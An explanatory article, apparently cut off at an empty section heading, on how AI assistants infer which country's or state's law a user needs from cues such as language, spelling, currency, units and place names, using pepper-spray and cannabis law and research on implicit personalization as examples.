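# Inferring a user's legal location from conversational cues in AI assistants

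## What does it mean to guess which country's law a user lives under?

The correct answer to "Can I carry pepper spray?" depends on which place's law applies. In California, section 22810 of the penal code, which FindLaw reproduces, lets most adults buy, keep and use a can of up to 2.5 ounces for self-defence. The section uses the term "tear gas", which includes pepper spray, according to the legal guide *Is It Legal to Carry Pepper Spray in California?* Canada treats the same can as a prohibited weapon, as Global News reported in *Legalizing pepper spray would give ‘false sense of security,’ experts warn*. Britain treats it as a firearm, with a maximum sentence of ten years for illegal import or possession, according to the government's border guidance, *Guns, knives, swords and other offensive weapons*.

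People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude questions like this, as well as questions about drugs, firearms, abortion and blasphemy, and they often don't say where they are. Between two people, this seldom matters. When a customer asks a shopkeeper in Leeds about pepper spray, both know the question is about Leeds. An assistant serves users in many countries through the same text box, so it can't tell where a user is from the setting alone.

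*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) describes four ways an assistant can respond to a question that names no country. It can ask which one the user means, compare several, explain the matter in general terms, or answer for one jurisdiction. Answering for a jurisdiction the user has not named is a guess, and the reply may not show that a guess was made. For example, a reply to a question about pepper spray such as "Yes, as long as the can holds no more than 2.5 ounces" applies California law without mentioning California. A user in Manchester could mistake it for British law and start carrying pepper spray.

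### The terms

A *jurisdiction* is a territory with its own law on the matter the user asks about. It may be a country or part of one, such as a US state or Scotland. Whether a territory counts as a jurisdiction depends on the question, because a province can have its own law on cannabis but none on pepper spray.

A user's *legal location* is the jurisdiction whose law they need to know for the question they asked. It depends on the question as much as on the person, so someone who asks two questions in one conversation can have two legal locations.

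A *locale-ambiguous question* is one whose correct answer depends on a place it does not name, such as "Can I carry pepper spray?" Adding "in Toronto" removes the ambiguity. "What is pepper spray made of?" is not locale-ambiguous, because the answer is the same everywhere. Wang and Suresh call locale-ambiguous prompts "jurisdictionally underspecified".

A *cue* is anything in the user's text that makes some locations more likely than others, such as a price in rupees or the spelling "colour". Few cues are enough to identify a country on their own. "Colour" makes the United States less likely, but it doesn't distinguish between Britain, Canada, India, Australia and many other places.

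A *prior* is how likely each location is before the assistant considers any cue in the text. With invented numbers, the prior for the pepper-spray question might be that of every 100 people who type it in English, 45 need US law, 15 Indian, 8 British and 4 Canadian, while the other 28 need the law of various other countries.

The *default jurisdiction* is the one a model answers for when the text names none. It is a single place, unlike the prior, which spreads probability over many. In the invented example, a model that always answered for the United States would have picked the most likely country but would still give the wrong country's law to 55 people in 100. The default may also differ from the most likely place, because a model can have a default without any estimate of where its users live.

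### Five things that usually coincide

"Where the user is" can refer to present position, home, citizenship, language or subject matter. For most people, most of the time, these all give the same country. If a British woman who lives in Leeds asks in English about carrying pepper spray there, every meaning gives the United Kingdom. The meanings differ for anyone who has moved, is about to move, or is asking for someone else. The four invented users below each ask the pepper-spray question.

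| Who asks | Is now in | Resides in | Nationality | Writes in | Asks about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A traveller | London | Los Angeles | Indian | Hindi | London |
| An emigrant | Toronto | Toronto | Polish | Polish | Toronto |
| A brother asking for his sister | Sydney | Sydney | Australian | English | Los Angeles |
| Someone planning a trip | Los Angeles | Los Angeles | American | English | London |

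The traveller's case is realistic. BSQ, a London law firm, writes in *Pepper Spray Offences* that it has represented several people, typically young female students from the United States, India and elsewhere, whom police called to interviews under caution after finding sprays on them. This is one firm's account of its own clients, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. It does show that people get into trouble when they unknowingly apply one place's law in another. Their current location is the right guide to which law applies to them, while their home, passport and language would mislead an assistant.

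For an emigrant, only language and nationality are misleading cues. Wang and Suresh point out that immigrants, international students, diaspora communities and heritage-language speakers often write in the language most comfortable to them, whichever country's rules they need. A Polish sentence typed in Toronto is good evidence that the writer knows Polish, weaker evidence that they have a Polish passport, and even weaker evidence that they need Polish law.

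The brother in Sydney is a harder case because every fact about him points to the wrong place. Even with his exact position, his address and a scan of his passport, an assistant would still need to learn that his sister lives in California. If he writes only "Can my sister carry pepper spray?", the assistant can't use spelling or currency cues to work out that she is in Los Angeles.

A user planning a trip presents the same difficulty, but the other country's law will apply only when they arrive. The U.S. State Department warns Americans in *United Kingdom* (2026) that they will be arrested if they bring pepper spray into the country, and advises them to start packing with an empty bag. The question is therefore most useful before departure, when the user's phone, spelling and billing address all still point to California.

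In all four rows, the legal location is the place the question is about, which is the usual rule. Other facts still matter, because a place's law can depend on who the person is. According to the same State Department guidance, free treatment under Britain's National Health Service is open only to UK residents, EU nationals and some visa holders, while a tourist pays 150% of the cost. Two people in the same London waiting room therefore share a legal location but can get different answers, and an assistant that correctly placed both in the United Kingdom would still need to know their residence, nationality or visa status.

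Nationality can also subject a user to a second country's law. The State Department warns that US citizens may face prosecution at home for crimes committed abroad, regardless of the local law. Such a user has two legal locations for one act, so an answer that covers only one is incomplete.

The pepper spray law that applies to a person tends to depend more on where they are than on where they are from. Australia's Northern Territory began a trial of legal sale and carrying in September 2025. According to the Northern Territory Government's *OC Spray Trial in the Northern Territory*, visitors can take part if they meet the same conditions as locals. They must be adults, show photo identification and sign a declaration about their record. ("OC" stands for oleoresin capsicum, the irritant in the spray.) NT Police, Fire & Emergency Services warns buyers in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that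 they may be breaking the law if they carry the spray into another state, so a driver about to cross the border needs to know the law on both sides.

### How finely the place has to be known

Knowing the country is sometimes enough. Although Canada is a federation, its federal criminal law governs pepper spray nationwide. The regulation, reproduced in the Justice Institute of British Columbia's *Prohibited Weapons*, prohibits any device designed to injure, immobilise or incapacitate a person with a gas, liquid, spray or powder. Provincial politicians who oppose the ban have to lobby the federal government. Alberta's did so in 2021, and CityNews (2026), in *Ford urges federal government to legalize use of pepper spray for self-defence*, reported that Ontario's premier did the same in March 2026. An assistant can therefore answer the pepper-spray question without knowing whether a user lives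 in Toronto or Calgary.

For questions about cannabis law, knowing that a user is in Canada is not enough. Nova Scotia has its own Cannabis Control Act, which its legislature amended in the spring of 2026, as Global News reported in *Nova Scotia rolls out new cannabis rules*. How precisely an assistant needs to know a user's location therefore depends on both the country and the topic.

Australia has the opposite arrangement to Canada's for pepper spray. New South Wales bans possession without a permit, and Western Australia treats the spray as a controlled weapon, according to Mondaq's *Is pepper spray legal in Australia?*. That article names Western Australia as the only exception to the ban, but it predates the Northern Territory's trial of legal pepper spray for self-defence. The trial now runs until 31 December 2026, according to *NT Government extends OC Spray Trial*, and the Territory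 is set to make the change permanent, according to the Otago Daily Times article *Pepper spray for self-defence made legal in Northern Territory*. An assistant that correctly infers that a user is in Australia therefore still can't tell them whether they may carry the spray. It could accurately say that most of the country bans it, but a user in Darwin would not learn that the Northern Territory's rules are different.

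For a question about drug possession in Australia, an assistant may need to know the user's state as well as the country. Mondaq's *Permanent Pill Testing In NSW Music Festivals* (2026) explains that in New South Wales the offence comes from a state Act and carries up to two years in prison. The answer can also depend on a much smaller area. At festivals where the state will test people's drugs, according to the article, health officials and police have agreed on a truce for personal quantities that applies only inside the testing area. The criminal law is the same there, but the risk of arrest is lower, and many people who ask "Will I get in trouble for this?" want to know about that risk.

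In the United States, abortion law, cannabis law and much of gun law depend on the state, so knowing only that a user is American tells an assistant little about which rules apply. In the United Kingdom, the same answer on pepper spray applies throughout the country, but the State Department notes that gun licences from England or Wales may not be valid in Scotland, and that Scotland's blood-alcohol limit for drivers is roughly 0.05, against 0.08 in the other nations. An assistant therefore needs to know which nation a British user is in when the question is about shotguns or drinking before driving. Blasphemy law is also set at different levels in different countries. Pakistan's offences are in its national penal code, while a number of northern Nigerian states apply their own sharia penal codes.

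Local or council rules, rather than state or national law, can decide matters such as planning and traffic violations. *Place Matters* (2025) therefore asks language models legal questions about named cities instead of countries.

An assistant therefore needs to know a user's location only as precisely as the answer depends on it. Correctly guessing Australia doesn't settle the pepper-spray question, because the answer varies within the country. But if a message might come from either Glasgow or Vancouver, the assistant doesn't need to work out which, because the answer is "no" in both.

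### Where an assistant's idea of the place comes from

A language model is the program that writes an AI assistant's replies. It uses patterns from a very large body of text to calculate which word or word fragment is likely to come next, repeating this step to build an answer. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company running the assistant places before the user's first message, usually where the user can't see it.

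A location can reach the model in four ways. The most direct is for the user to state it, in the question or earlier in the conversation, as in "I'm in Alberta". Even a plain statement may concern the wrong one of the five things above. When the trip planner says "I'm in Los Angeles", she is correct about where she is, but that doesn't identify the law she needs.

A user's words may imply which country she lives in without naming it. If she mentions her flat, her GP and a £200 fine, most readers would guess that she lives in the UK.

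A user's device or account may supply their location, for instance through an IP address or the country on a billing record. The company can then pass the location to the model, for example in the system prompt. This data indicates where a person is or pays from, which may not be the country whose law they live under.

Failing all of these, the model falls back on its default jurisdiction.

The four can be hard to tell apart from outside. If an assistant answers a bare question about pepper spray with American law, it may have picked up a cue in the wording, received a location along with the message, or had no information about where the user was. Wang and Suresh point out that companies may add instructions that outsiders cannot see, even when a tester sends no system prompt. A reply that fits the user's country therefore does not prove that the model inferred anything from the text.

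The sources can also disagree. A user with a US billing address may mention a flat in Glasgow, and the assistant then has to weigh the two cues or ask the user. An implied location is also hard to distinguish from a default when the only cue is the language of the message. Every message carries at least that cue, and a model may have one default for questions in English and another for the same questions in Chinese.

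## What do language, spelling, currency, place names and units reveal?

### Language and script

The language of a message rules out most of the world, but it seldom leaves just one country. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) note that French is the official language of 29 countries, including Switzerland, Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They wrote questions in 12 languages, only four of which had just one country with at least a million native speakers. Spanish had 20, including the United States. A woman who asks in Spanish whether she may end a pregnancy could live in Spain, which allows abortion on request in the first 14 weeks, or in El Salvador, which bans it entirely.

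The script a user writes in can help narrow down their country. Punjabi speakers in India mostly write in the Gurmukhi script, while those in Pakistan use a form of the Arabic script, so a question about blasphemy in Punjabi written in Arabic script probably comes from Pakistan. Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional Chinese characters, while mainland China and Singapore use simplified ones. But many people type Punjabi or Arabic in Latin letters on their phones, which removes this cue.

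A writer's country is hard to infer from Arabic. Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language shared across the Arab world, reveals almost nothing about it. Everyday dialect reveals more, but dialects cross national borders. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), a dialect-naming program classed text meant to sound Emirati as Gulf Arabic, which is also spoken outside the Emirates. Saudi Arabia alone has several major varieties.

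*Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification* (2026) compares several programs on 200 sentences from Doha, the capital of Qatar. One program had to pick a single country for each sentence, and it picked Qatar 144 times. Another could pick any number of countries, and it labeled 199 of the sentences as valid in Qatar, 200 in Saudi Arabia, 198 in Oman and 194 in Libya. Neither count is fully reliable, because the first program had trained on the collection that the sentences came from, and the second seems to have accepted too many countries, given its result for Libya. Still, a program that must pick one country can't show how many others would fit.

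General-purpose language models may do worse than such specialised programs. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) tested a range of language models on naming the dialect of a question, and many scored below chance. CAMeL Tools, a ready-made dialect identifier, had the highest average score.

### Spelling and vocabulary

The choice between "colour" and "color" is only a rough guide to an English speaker's country. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) notes that Canadian spelling follows British except that it keeps "-ize", and that Philippine English follows American spelling. "Organize" next to "colour" therefore suggests Canada, though some British publishers also prefer "-ize", and "color" fits a user in Manila as well as one in Chicago. Vocabulary is sometimes more specific, as with "hot press", which is Irish for a linen closet. More often, regions differ in how frequently they use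 a word. The British linguist who advised Oh and colleagues rated "ring" for a phone call as common but not obligatory, since British people also say "call".

The strength of a cue such as spelling or currency depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often it appears in messages from one place than in messages from another. In an invented example, if 80% of Canadians and 4% of people in the United States spelled "color" as "colour", the ratio would be 20. A cue with a ratio of 1 does not help distinguish the two places, however common it is in both.

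*The WiLI benchmark dataset for written language identification* (2018) reports the best results from a 2014 competition that tested how well software separates national varieties of a language. The winning program for Portuguese distinguished Brazilian from European text correctly 95.60% of the time. The winner for English distinguished American from British text correctly only 63.94% of the time, when random guessing would be right about half the time.

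*Discriminating Similar Languages* (2016) reports that some of the American and British texts carried the wrong country label, so the English score may understate what the programs could do. The Portuguese score may be too high, because researchers in this field commonly label newspaper articles with the newspaper's home country, and a program can then succeed by recognising the names of Brazilian politicians without learning much about Brazilian grammar. *Discriminating Similar Languages* also reports that native speakers given the same task found it hard to distinguish the two kinds of Portuguese, or the Spanish of Argentina from that of Spain.

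Part of the difficulty is that many short sentences are equally good in several countries. *Common Ground, Diverse Roots* (2024) describes this as a recurring problem for programs that must give each sentence one label. If 40 of every 100 sentences fit Argentina and Spain equally well, even a perfect program would get only about 80 right, because the text of those 40 doesn't contain the information needed to do better than guess.

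Programs that identify varieties of a language tend to confuse neighbouring countries. *A Low Dimensionality Representation for Language Variety Identification* (2017) reports a test on 200 cases each of Spanish from Argentina, Chile, Mexico, Peru and Spain. The program classified 711 of the 1,000 cases correctly, compared with about 200 expected from random guessing. Its most common error was labelling Peruvian Spanish as Chilean, which happened 28 times. It correctly labelled 151 of the Chilean cases, so the label "Chile" has a likelihood ratio of about 5.4 (151 divided by 28) for Chile over Peru. If the two countries were equally likely beforehand, that label would make Chile about 84% likely against Peru. This is useful evidence, but relying on it would still place about one in six of these people under the wrong country's law.

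Oh and colleagues ran the largest recent test of this kind on English. They had language models write conversations between a user and an assistant in American English, then rewrote each in eight other national varieties, following rules that native linguists had checked. The content stayed the same, so no city or currency revealed the variety. They asked 17 language models to name the variety. The best models reached about 70% accuracy, and every model averaged below 40% on Canadian English. Claude Opus 4.1 recognised 33% of the Canadian conversations and labelled 31% of them American. Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, labelled 69% of them American.

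Those error rates limit how well a model's answer can distinguish Americans from Canadians. Even if Claude Opus 4.1 labeled every American conversation American, it would apply that label only 3.2 times as often to Americans as to Canadians (100 divided by 31). For Qwen3-235B, the ratio would be at most about 1.4. An assistant's judgment that a message is in American English is therefore weak evidence that the writer is American rather than Canadian.

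Oh and colleagues found that short conversations often fit several varieties, while conversations with eight turns almost always fit only one. In the version of the test with the most dialect grammar, every model with fewer than eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) would have done better by always answering "British". Many legal questions are only one or two sentences long, so they're closer to the short conversations.

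The conversations in this test are also more consistent than real ones, because each imaginary user writes in a single national variety, while real users pick up spellings from their schools, employers and phones. Oh and colleagues therefore also tried real text from six countries, excluding passages that mentioned places such as Sydney or currencies such as the Nigerian naira. A small model, Qwen3-8B, named the right variety 38.9% of the time, and 58.3% after extra training on the test's conversations. Larger and newer models may do better on this text.

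British and Australian English are especially close in writing. In *DiaLLM* (2026), a program that identifies varieties of English labelled over 80% of model-written British English text as Australian. This may reflect oddities of model-written text as much as any real similarity, but it is a reason not to treat "colour" and "organise" as proof that someone is in Britain.

### Money, units, dates and phone numbers

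A price in dollars makes Britain and India unlikely but leaves many other countries possible. The United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Jamaica, Fiji and Namibia all have their own dollar, and Ecuador, El Salvador and Panama use the American one. Mexico, Chile and Argentina also use the "$" sign for their pesos. The words "peso" and "rupee" each fit several countries too. Sometimes the amount is more informative than the symbol. For example, a $900 lunch is more plausible in Jamaica than in Ohio.

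Different jurisdictions can also share a currency. A pound sign suggests the United Kingdom, but it doesn't show whether the user is in England or Scotland. Jersey and the Isle of Man also use pounds and make their own criminal law. The euro narrows the location even less, because more than twenty countries use it.

American dollars appear in written English more often than other currencies. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) searched a large collection of web text and found "USD" 113 million times, compared with 58 million for the other currencies in their study combined. Text like this gives a model trained on it far more examples of American prices than of any other kind, which could lead it to read a bare "$" as American even when the user is in Auckland.

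Units of measurement are a good cue for the United States, since few other countries use Fahrenheit. They work less well elsewhere. British people drive in miles but read the weather in Celsius, and Miao and colleagues left the United Kingdom out of their questions about distances and room sizes because its usage is mixed. Canada is officially metric, yet many Canadians give their height in feet and their weight in pounds. The number words "lakh" (100,000) and "crore" (ten million) can suggest that a user is in South Asia, but not in which country.

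Americans usually put the month first in numeric dates and most other English speakers put the day first, so 13/04/2026 suggests a writer outside the United States. But 04/05/2026 could be April 5 or May 4. The order is clear only when the day number is above 12, as it is for 221 of the 365 dates in an ordinary year.

Phone numbers are often more specific, because each country or group of countries sets its own format. Miao and colleagues use the pattern 01 23 45 67 89 as a hint of France. The United States and Canada share a format and the +1 code, so only the area code tells them apart. They also share an emergency number, so someone who mentions calling 911 could be in either country.

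### Place names and institutions

A place name is the most obvious cue and often the best one, but some places share names. Perth could be in Australia, Scotland or Ontario, and Birmingham could be in England or Alabama. Another detail in the message, such as a road, a team or a price, usually shows which one the user means.

The names of agencies, shops and laws can establish a location just as firmly. Few people outside the United Kingdom deal with HMRC, its tax office, or the DVLA, which issues driving licences in Great Britain. Institutions can also identify the right level of government. A mention of "Police Scotland" is enough to place a question about a shotgun licence in Scotland, which a pound sign could not do.

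A health scheme, law or retailer can have the same name in several countries, so the name alone may not show where a user is. Americans and Australians both have a public health scheme called Medicare, and Canadians often use the word for theirs. Britain, New Zealand and Singapore each have a Misuse of Drugs Act, with very different penalties. Miao and colleagues use Fnac as a French cue, Flipkart as an Indian one and Coupang as a South Korean one, but Fnac also has shops in Belgium, Spain and Portugal.

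### Cues of the person and cues of the place

Language, spelling, word choice, date order and units of measurement are evidence of where somebody learned to write, because people keep these habits when they move. An Englishwoman who moves to Ohio doesn't immediately start writing "color", and she may think in Celsius for the rest of her life. Even the choice between two English synonyms can carry traces of a writer's native language, according to earlier research that Miao and colleagues cite.

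Currency, agencies, local shops and emergency numbers depend on where a person is. The same woman has to pay in dollars from her first day and deal with American offices soon after. A person usually comes under the new country's law at the same time, so this second group of cues is better evidence of legal location. For the Polish emigrant in Toronto from the previous section, a mention of an Ontario health card should count for more than a page of fluent Polish.

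*Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with both kinds of cue. An invented school principal in Cape Town writes about loving Belgian beer, says "yebo", and adds that "our bottle stores" sell it. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, guessed South Africa. Its explanation cited "yebo", a Zulu word for "yes" that South Africans commonly use, and "our bottle stores", which implied a shop near the writer. Although Belgium was the only country the post came close to naming, GPT-4 gave the beer no weight because people can buy that brand all over the world.

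"Yebo" on its own points to the writer's background rather than their location, since a South African could say it in London. "Bottle store" is also partly a habit of speech, but "our" ties it to the writer's surroundings. When a rewrite replaced the revealing words with neutral ones, GPT-4 no longer listed South Africa. It guessed the United States, Canada and Australia, partly because people there call the head of a school a principal, although South Africans do too. With no strong cue left, the model chose larger or more familiar countries. When a different tool masked "Belgian" but left "yebo" in place, GPT-4 guessed South Africa again.

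In a second invented post, a writer in Auckland compares the local seafood with lobsters from Maine and says that "kaimoana", a Māori word for seafood, is excellent "around here". GPT-4 chose New Zealand over Maine. In both posts, words such as "our" and "here" distinguish the place where the writer lives from a place they only mention.

A currency or place name may point to somewhere other than the place whose law matters to the user, so the assistant has to work out how each place relates to the question. A user in Dublin may paste in an American news story about abortion that mentions dollars and a Texas court, then ask whether "this" is legal. Someone in Nairobi may give the price of a phone app in US dollars because the company sells it that way. A traveller may describe an arrest in Bangkok last year while worrying about a job application in Melbourne.

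### Combining cues with Bayes' rule

Most messages contain several weak cues, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine them. In its odds form, for two places A and B, it reads:

P(A | cue) / P(B | cue) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(cue | A) / P(cue | B)]

P(A) is the prior probability of A, and P(A | cue) is its probability given the cue. P(cue | A) is how often the cue appears in messages from A. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

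Suppose a user writes, "My cousin left some cannabis gummies at my place, a weird green colour, worth about $40. Can I get in trouble for keeping them?" The answer depends heavily on the country, since Canada has legalised cannabis for adults and New Zealand hasn't. Every number below is invented to illustrate the method. The starting weights reuse the prior from the pepper-spray example and add 3 users in Australia and 1 in New Zealand. The calculation omits all other countries for brevity.

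Suppose first that "colour" is 20 times as common in messages from the other five countries as in messages from the United States. Before that cue, the odds of the United States over Canada are 45 to 4. After it, they are 45 to 80, so Canada is more likely. India becomes the most likely country overall, with a weight of 300.

Suppose that prices in dollars are equally common in messages from the four dollar countries, and 50 times as common there as in messages from India or Britain. A price in dollars then nearly rules out India and Britain, but it doesn't help distinguish the United States from Canada, or Canada from Australia, because the likelihood ratio between any two dollar countries is 1.

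| Country | Starting weight | After "colour" | After dollars | Share | After "in Hamilton" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 45 | 45 | 45 | 21% | 45 | 2% |
| India | 15 | 300 | 6 | 3% | 6 | under 1% |
| Britain | 8 | 160 | 3.2 | 1% | 3.2 | under 1% |
| Canada | 4 | 80 | 80 | 37% | 1,600 | 64% |
| Australia | 3 | 60 | 60 | 28% | 60 | 2% |
| New Zealand | 1 | 20 | 20 | 9% | 800 | 32% |

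After two cues Canada leads with 37%, so an assistant that assumed the user was in Canada would be wrong more often than right. Now the user adds "I live in Hamilton". Ontario has a large city of that name and New Zealand a smaller one, but the smaller city can be the stronger cue because a larger share of its country's messages may contain the phrase. Suppose that the phrase is 20 times as common in Canadian messages as in American ones, 40 times as common in New Zealand messages, and as rare in the other countries' messages as in American ones. Canada then rises to 64% and New Zealand to 32%.

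The United States' share of the total weight falls from well over half to 2%. But the place name leaves two possible countries, and the answer to the question in one is the opposite of the answer in the other. A mention of the Ontario government would settle which country the user is in, which more British-style spelling could not do.

### When cues repeat each other

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the cues are independent, meaning that, among people in the same place, one cue makes the next no more or less likely. Spelling cues are far from independent. Suppose that the gummies message, before any mention of Hamilton, also contained "favourite" and "neighbour", each with a ratio of 20 against the United States. Treating all the spellings as independent would multiply the weight of every other country by another 400, and the American share would fall from 21% to about 0.07%,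 or one chance in 1,500.

That certainty is false. The people in the United States who write "colour" are mostly people who learned to spell elsewhere, or whose devices use British spelling, and they will nearly all write "favourite" too. The correct calculation asks how common the second cue is among people who have already shown the first:

P(cue 1 and cue 2 | A) = P(cue 1 | A) × P(cue 2 | A and cue 1)

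If 95 of every 100 people in the United States who write "colour" also write "favourite", compared with 98 of every 100 elsewhere, the second word has a ratio of about 1.03 instead of 20. If "neighbour" is treated the same way, the American share is still about 20%. Counting the three spellings as separate clues, when they reflect one habit, makes the United States look roughly 300 times less likely than it should.

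Spelling, date order and the use of Celsius tend to reflect where a person grew up, so they can mislead an assistant about people who have moved. An Englishwoman living in Ohio can give a dozen British cues in one conversation, but because they share an origin, they are not independent evidence of where she lives. An assistant that treats them as independent will be almost certain that she needs English law. One mention of the Ohio Bureau of Motor Vehicles should outweigh them all, because it doesn't come from her upbringing.

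Cues about place can also duplicate each other. If a user pastes in a British newspaper report about a man arrested for carrying pepper spray, the pound signs, the police force and the name of the court are together strong evidence that the report is British. Whether they also suggest that the user is in Britain depends on why the user pasted it, and more British details from the same report would not reveal that reason.

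## How does a language model form a guess and act on it?

A language model can guess where a user is without a separate component for the task, because it learns from text in which certain wordings appear alongside certain facts. For example, "solicitor" and "£" tend to appear on pages about British law, and "attorney" and "$" on pages about American law. A model trained to predict the next word on such pages learns these associations because they improve its predictions. If a user asks whether a solicitor could reduce her £200 fine for carrying pepper spray, words about British law become more likely in the reply, even if she never mentions Britain.

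In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) tested whether models interpret words differently depending on where the user is said to be from. For example, a "bonnet" is usually part of a car to British people and a hat to Americans. They told an early version of ChatGPT that the user was either a British English speaker living in London or an American English speaker living in New York, then asked for a word associated with each of 36 words like "bonnet". ChatGPT's replies fitted the American meaning 46% of the time for the New Yorker and 36% for the Londoner. For Vicuna, a smaller open model, the figures were 62% and 33%.

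Cai and colleagues suggest that a model gives weight to earlier words in the conversation when it predicts the next one, so "New York" changes what is likely to follow "bonnet". They did not look inside the models to check this. Their test also stated the user's background, so it shows that a model can use a background it is given, not that it can infer one from spelling.

Prediction of this kind can move an answer in the same direction as Bayes' rule would, but the model doesn't have to calculate a probability for each country or choose a single country before it starts writing. A reply could even combine one country's rule with another's penalty.

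### Implicit personalization as a causal question

*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) studies implicit personalization, in which a model infers a user's background from the wording of a question and changes its answer to fit. Its example is the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests that the user means an American football, which is brown, while "colour" makes a black and white ball more likely. A model that didn't personalize could mention both.

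They represent the process as a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first directly affects the second. It has four parts: the user's text X, its meaning S, the inferred background B and the answer Y. The text affects both the meaning and the inferred background, and the meaning affects the answer. What they want to know is whether the inferred background affects the answer too. In their notation, it does if there are two backgrounds b₀ and b₁ for which

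P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁))

"do(B = b₀)" means setting the background to b₀ by intervention, instead of finding a user who already has it. The model is personalizing if switching the inferred background from American to British changes how likely each answer is while the meaning of the question stays the same.

The difficulty is that B is somewhere inside the model, and Jin and colleagues considered finding and changing it to be beyond the methods of the time. They used what they call *indirect intervention*, which changes the text instead:

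1. Take a question written in one variety, such as American English.
2. Rewrite it in the other variety without changing its meaning.
3. Put both versions to the model and compare the two answers.
4. Repeat this for many questions, and test whether the typical similarity between paired answers falls below a preset threshold.

The method works only if the rewriting in step 2 preserves the question's meaning. Otherwise, the answers may differ because the questions ask about different things. Jin and colleagues consider this a fairly minor concern, given how well current models rewrite text. It would matter more for legal questions, because legal terms often mean different things in different countries. A "public school" is run by the state in the United States, but in England the phrase usually means an expensive private school. Adapting a question about discipline in public schools from one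 country to the other would therefore require changing more than the spelling.

### The American and British test

To test the method, Jin and colleagues built AmbrQA, a set of 1,650 questions with different answers for American and British users. Half are opinion questions from an existing collection, such as whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. The other half are factual questions that GPT-4 helped write, such as "What is the national flag?" GPT-4 then added American or British marker words to each question, and the researchers made a second version by swapping those words for their counterparts, using 203 word pairs such as "color" and "colour" or "metro" and "tube".

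All seven models gave significantly different answers to the two versions. The models, all now old, were GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2, two sizes of Vicuna, and Alpaca. Their average similarity scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.85, where 1 means the answers match. The result also held when Jin and colleagues analysed the factual and opinion questions separately.

This doesn't show that the answers changed in the correct direction. For free-text answers, GPT-4 rated how similar the two replies were, without checking either against the right answer for that country. A model that described a brown ball to British users and a black and white one to Americans could get the same score as a model that did the reverse. The threshold is also a weak baseline, because a model's answers can vary with any change of wording. Swapping "metro" for "subway", both American terms, might also have lowered the similarity.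 Without testing swaps like that, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from an inferred nationality.

Another experiment by Jin and colleagues did score correctness, and it shows that adapting to a user can make answers worse. A user stated a true or false belief and then asked a factual question. GPT-4's accuracy was 88.7% after a true statement and about seven percentage points lower after a false one.

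### Inferring the country without using it

Units of measurement let researchers check the direction of a change, because each country has a standard answer. Miao and colleagues used them to build CAPRI, a set of 4,992 English conversations with imaginary users from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each conversation comes with a picture and ends with a question about it, such as the temperature on a thermometer or the price of a chair. Using a picture keeps units out of the question. In 3,672 of the conversations, the answer needs a unit or currency that depends on the country. The others ask about times of day and rough quantities, which have no single right answer.

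Every conversation comes in versions with different amounts of information about the user:

| Cue level | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| No conversation | Only the final question and the picture |
| Neutral | A conversation with the cues replaced by phrases such as "an online platform" |
| One cue | The conversation up to the first cue, such as a name or a phone number, then the question |
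| Two cues | The conversation up to the second cue, then the question |
| Full | The whole conversation, with both cues |
| Stated | The neutral conversation with "I am from [country]" added |

Miao and colleagues asked the models to name the user's country and, in a separate task, to answer the user's question. They scored these answers only on the unit, so "40 °C" would count as correct for a French user even if the thermometer showed 30. The instructions for the second task asked for an answer that suited the user's "preference and cultural background", so a model's use of the wrong unit can't be explained by the lack of a request to personalize.

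People who had lived in the relevant countries also tried the second task. Excluding those who had not followed the instructions, they used the right unit 91% of the time, so the cues were clear enough for a person to act on. They did worse, at 75%, on American conversations that the researchers had mixed in as a check. Even people who can recognise an American user sometimes answer in the units they are used to.

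With no cues, the models almost never named the right country, but they chose the right unit about 30–60% of the time. A sensible guess is often right, since nine of the ten countries use Celsius. With one cue, the models named the right country about 80% of the time, but their choice of units improved much more slowly. After two cues, they almost always named the right country but still chose the right unit less often. When the user stated a country, this gap narrowed for every model family except Llama.

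Part of the problem was that the models could infer a user's background and could choose units to match a background, but didn't connect the two. Letting them write out their reasoning before answering improved their choice of units, and telling them to infer the user's background first improved it much more. With that instruction, the best reasoning model in each family chose the right unit at least as often as it named the right country. The smaller Qwen and Gemma models still chose the right unit clearly less often than they named the right country.

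The models' written reasoning suggests why size matters. Miao and colleagues searched it for explicit links between a country and a unit, such as "the user is from China, so maybe the unit should be km/h". When the models were told to infer the user's background first, such links appeared in 71% of cases for the smaller Qwen model and 97% for the larger one. For the three Gemma models, from smallest to largest, the figures were 3%, 37% and 93%. These are probably underestimates, because the search missed links made without words like "so".

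Knowing where a user is and answering for that place are therefore separate abilities. A model might correctly answer "the United Kingdom" when a user in Leeds asks where she seems to live, but still apply California's rule when she asks about pepper spray. CAPRI doesn't test law, so it can't show how often this happens. The gap could be larger for legal questions because laws are harder to recall than currencies, or smaller because asking whether something is legal makes it more obvious that the place matters. To control costs, Miao and colleagues tested only one closed model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Larger models may be more reliable at using the location they infer.

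Closing the gap also makes the accuracy of the guess more important, because the model acts on its wrong guesses more often too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model correctly guesses the country of 80 out of 100 users, none of whom are American. If it gives the guessed country's law 60% of the time and American law otherwise, 48 users get the right law, 12 get the law of a wrongly guessed country and 40 get American law. If it always gives the guessed country's law, 80 users get the right law, but the number who get the law of a wrongly guessed country rises from 12 to 20.

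### The country a model names and the country it answers for

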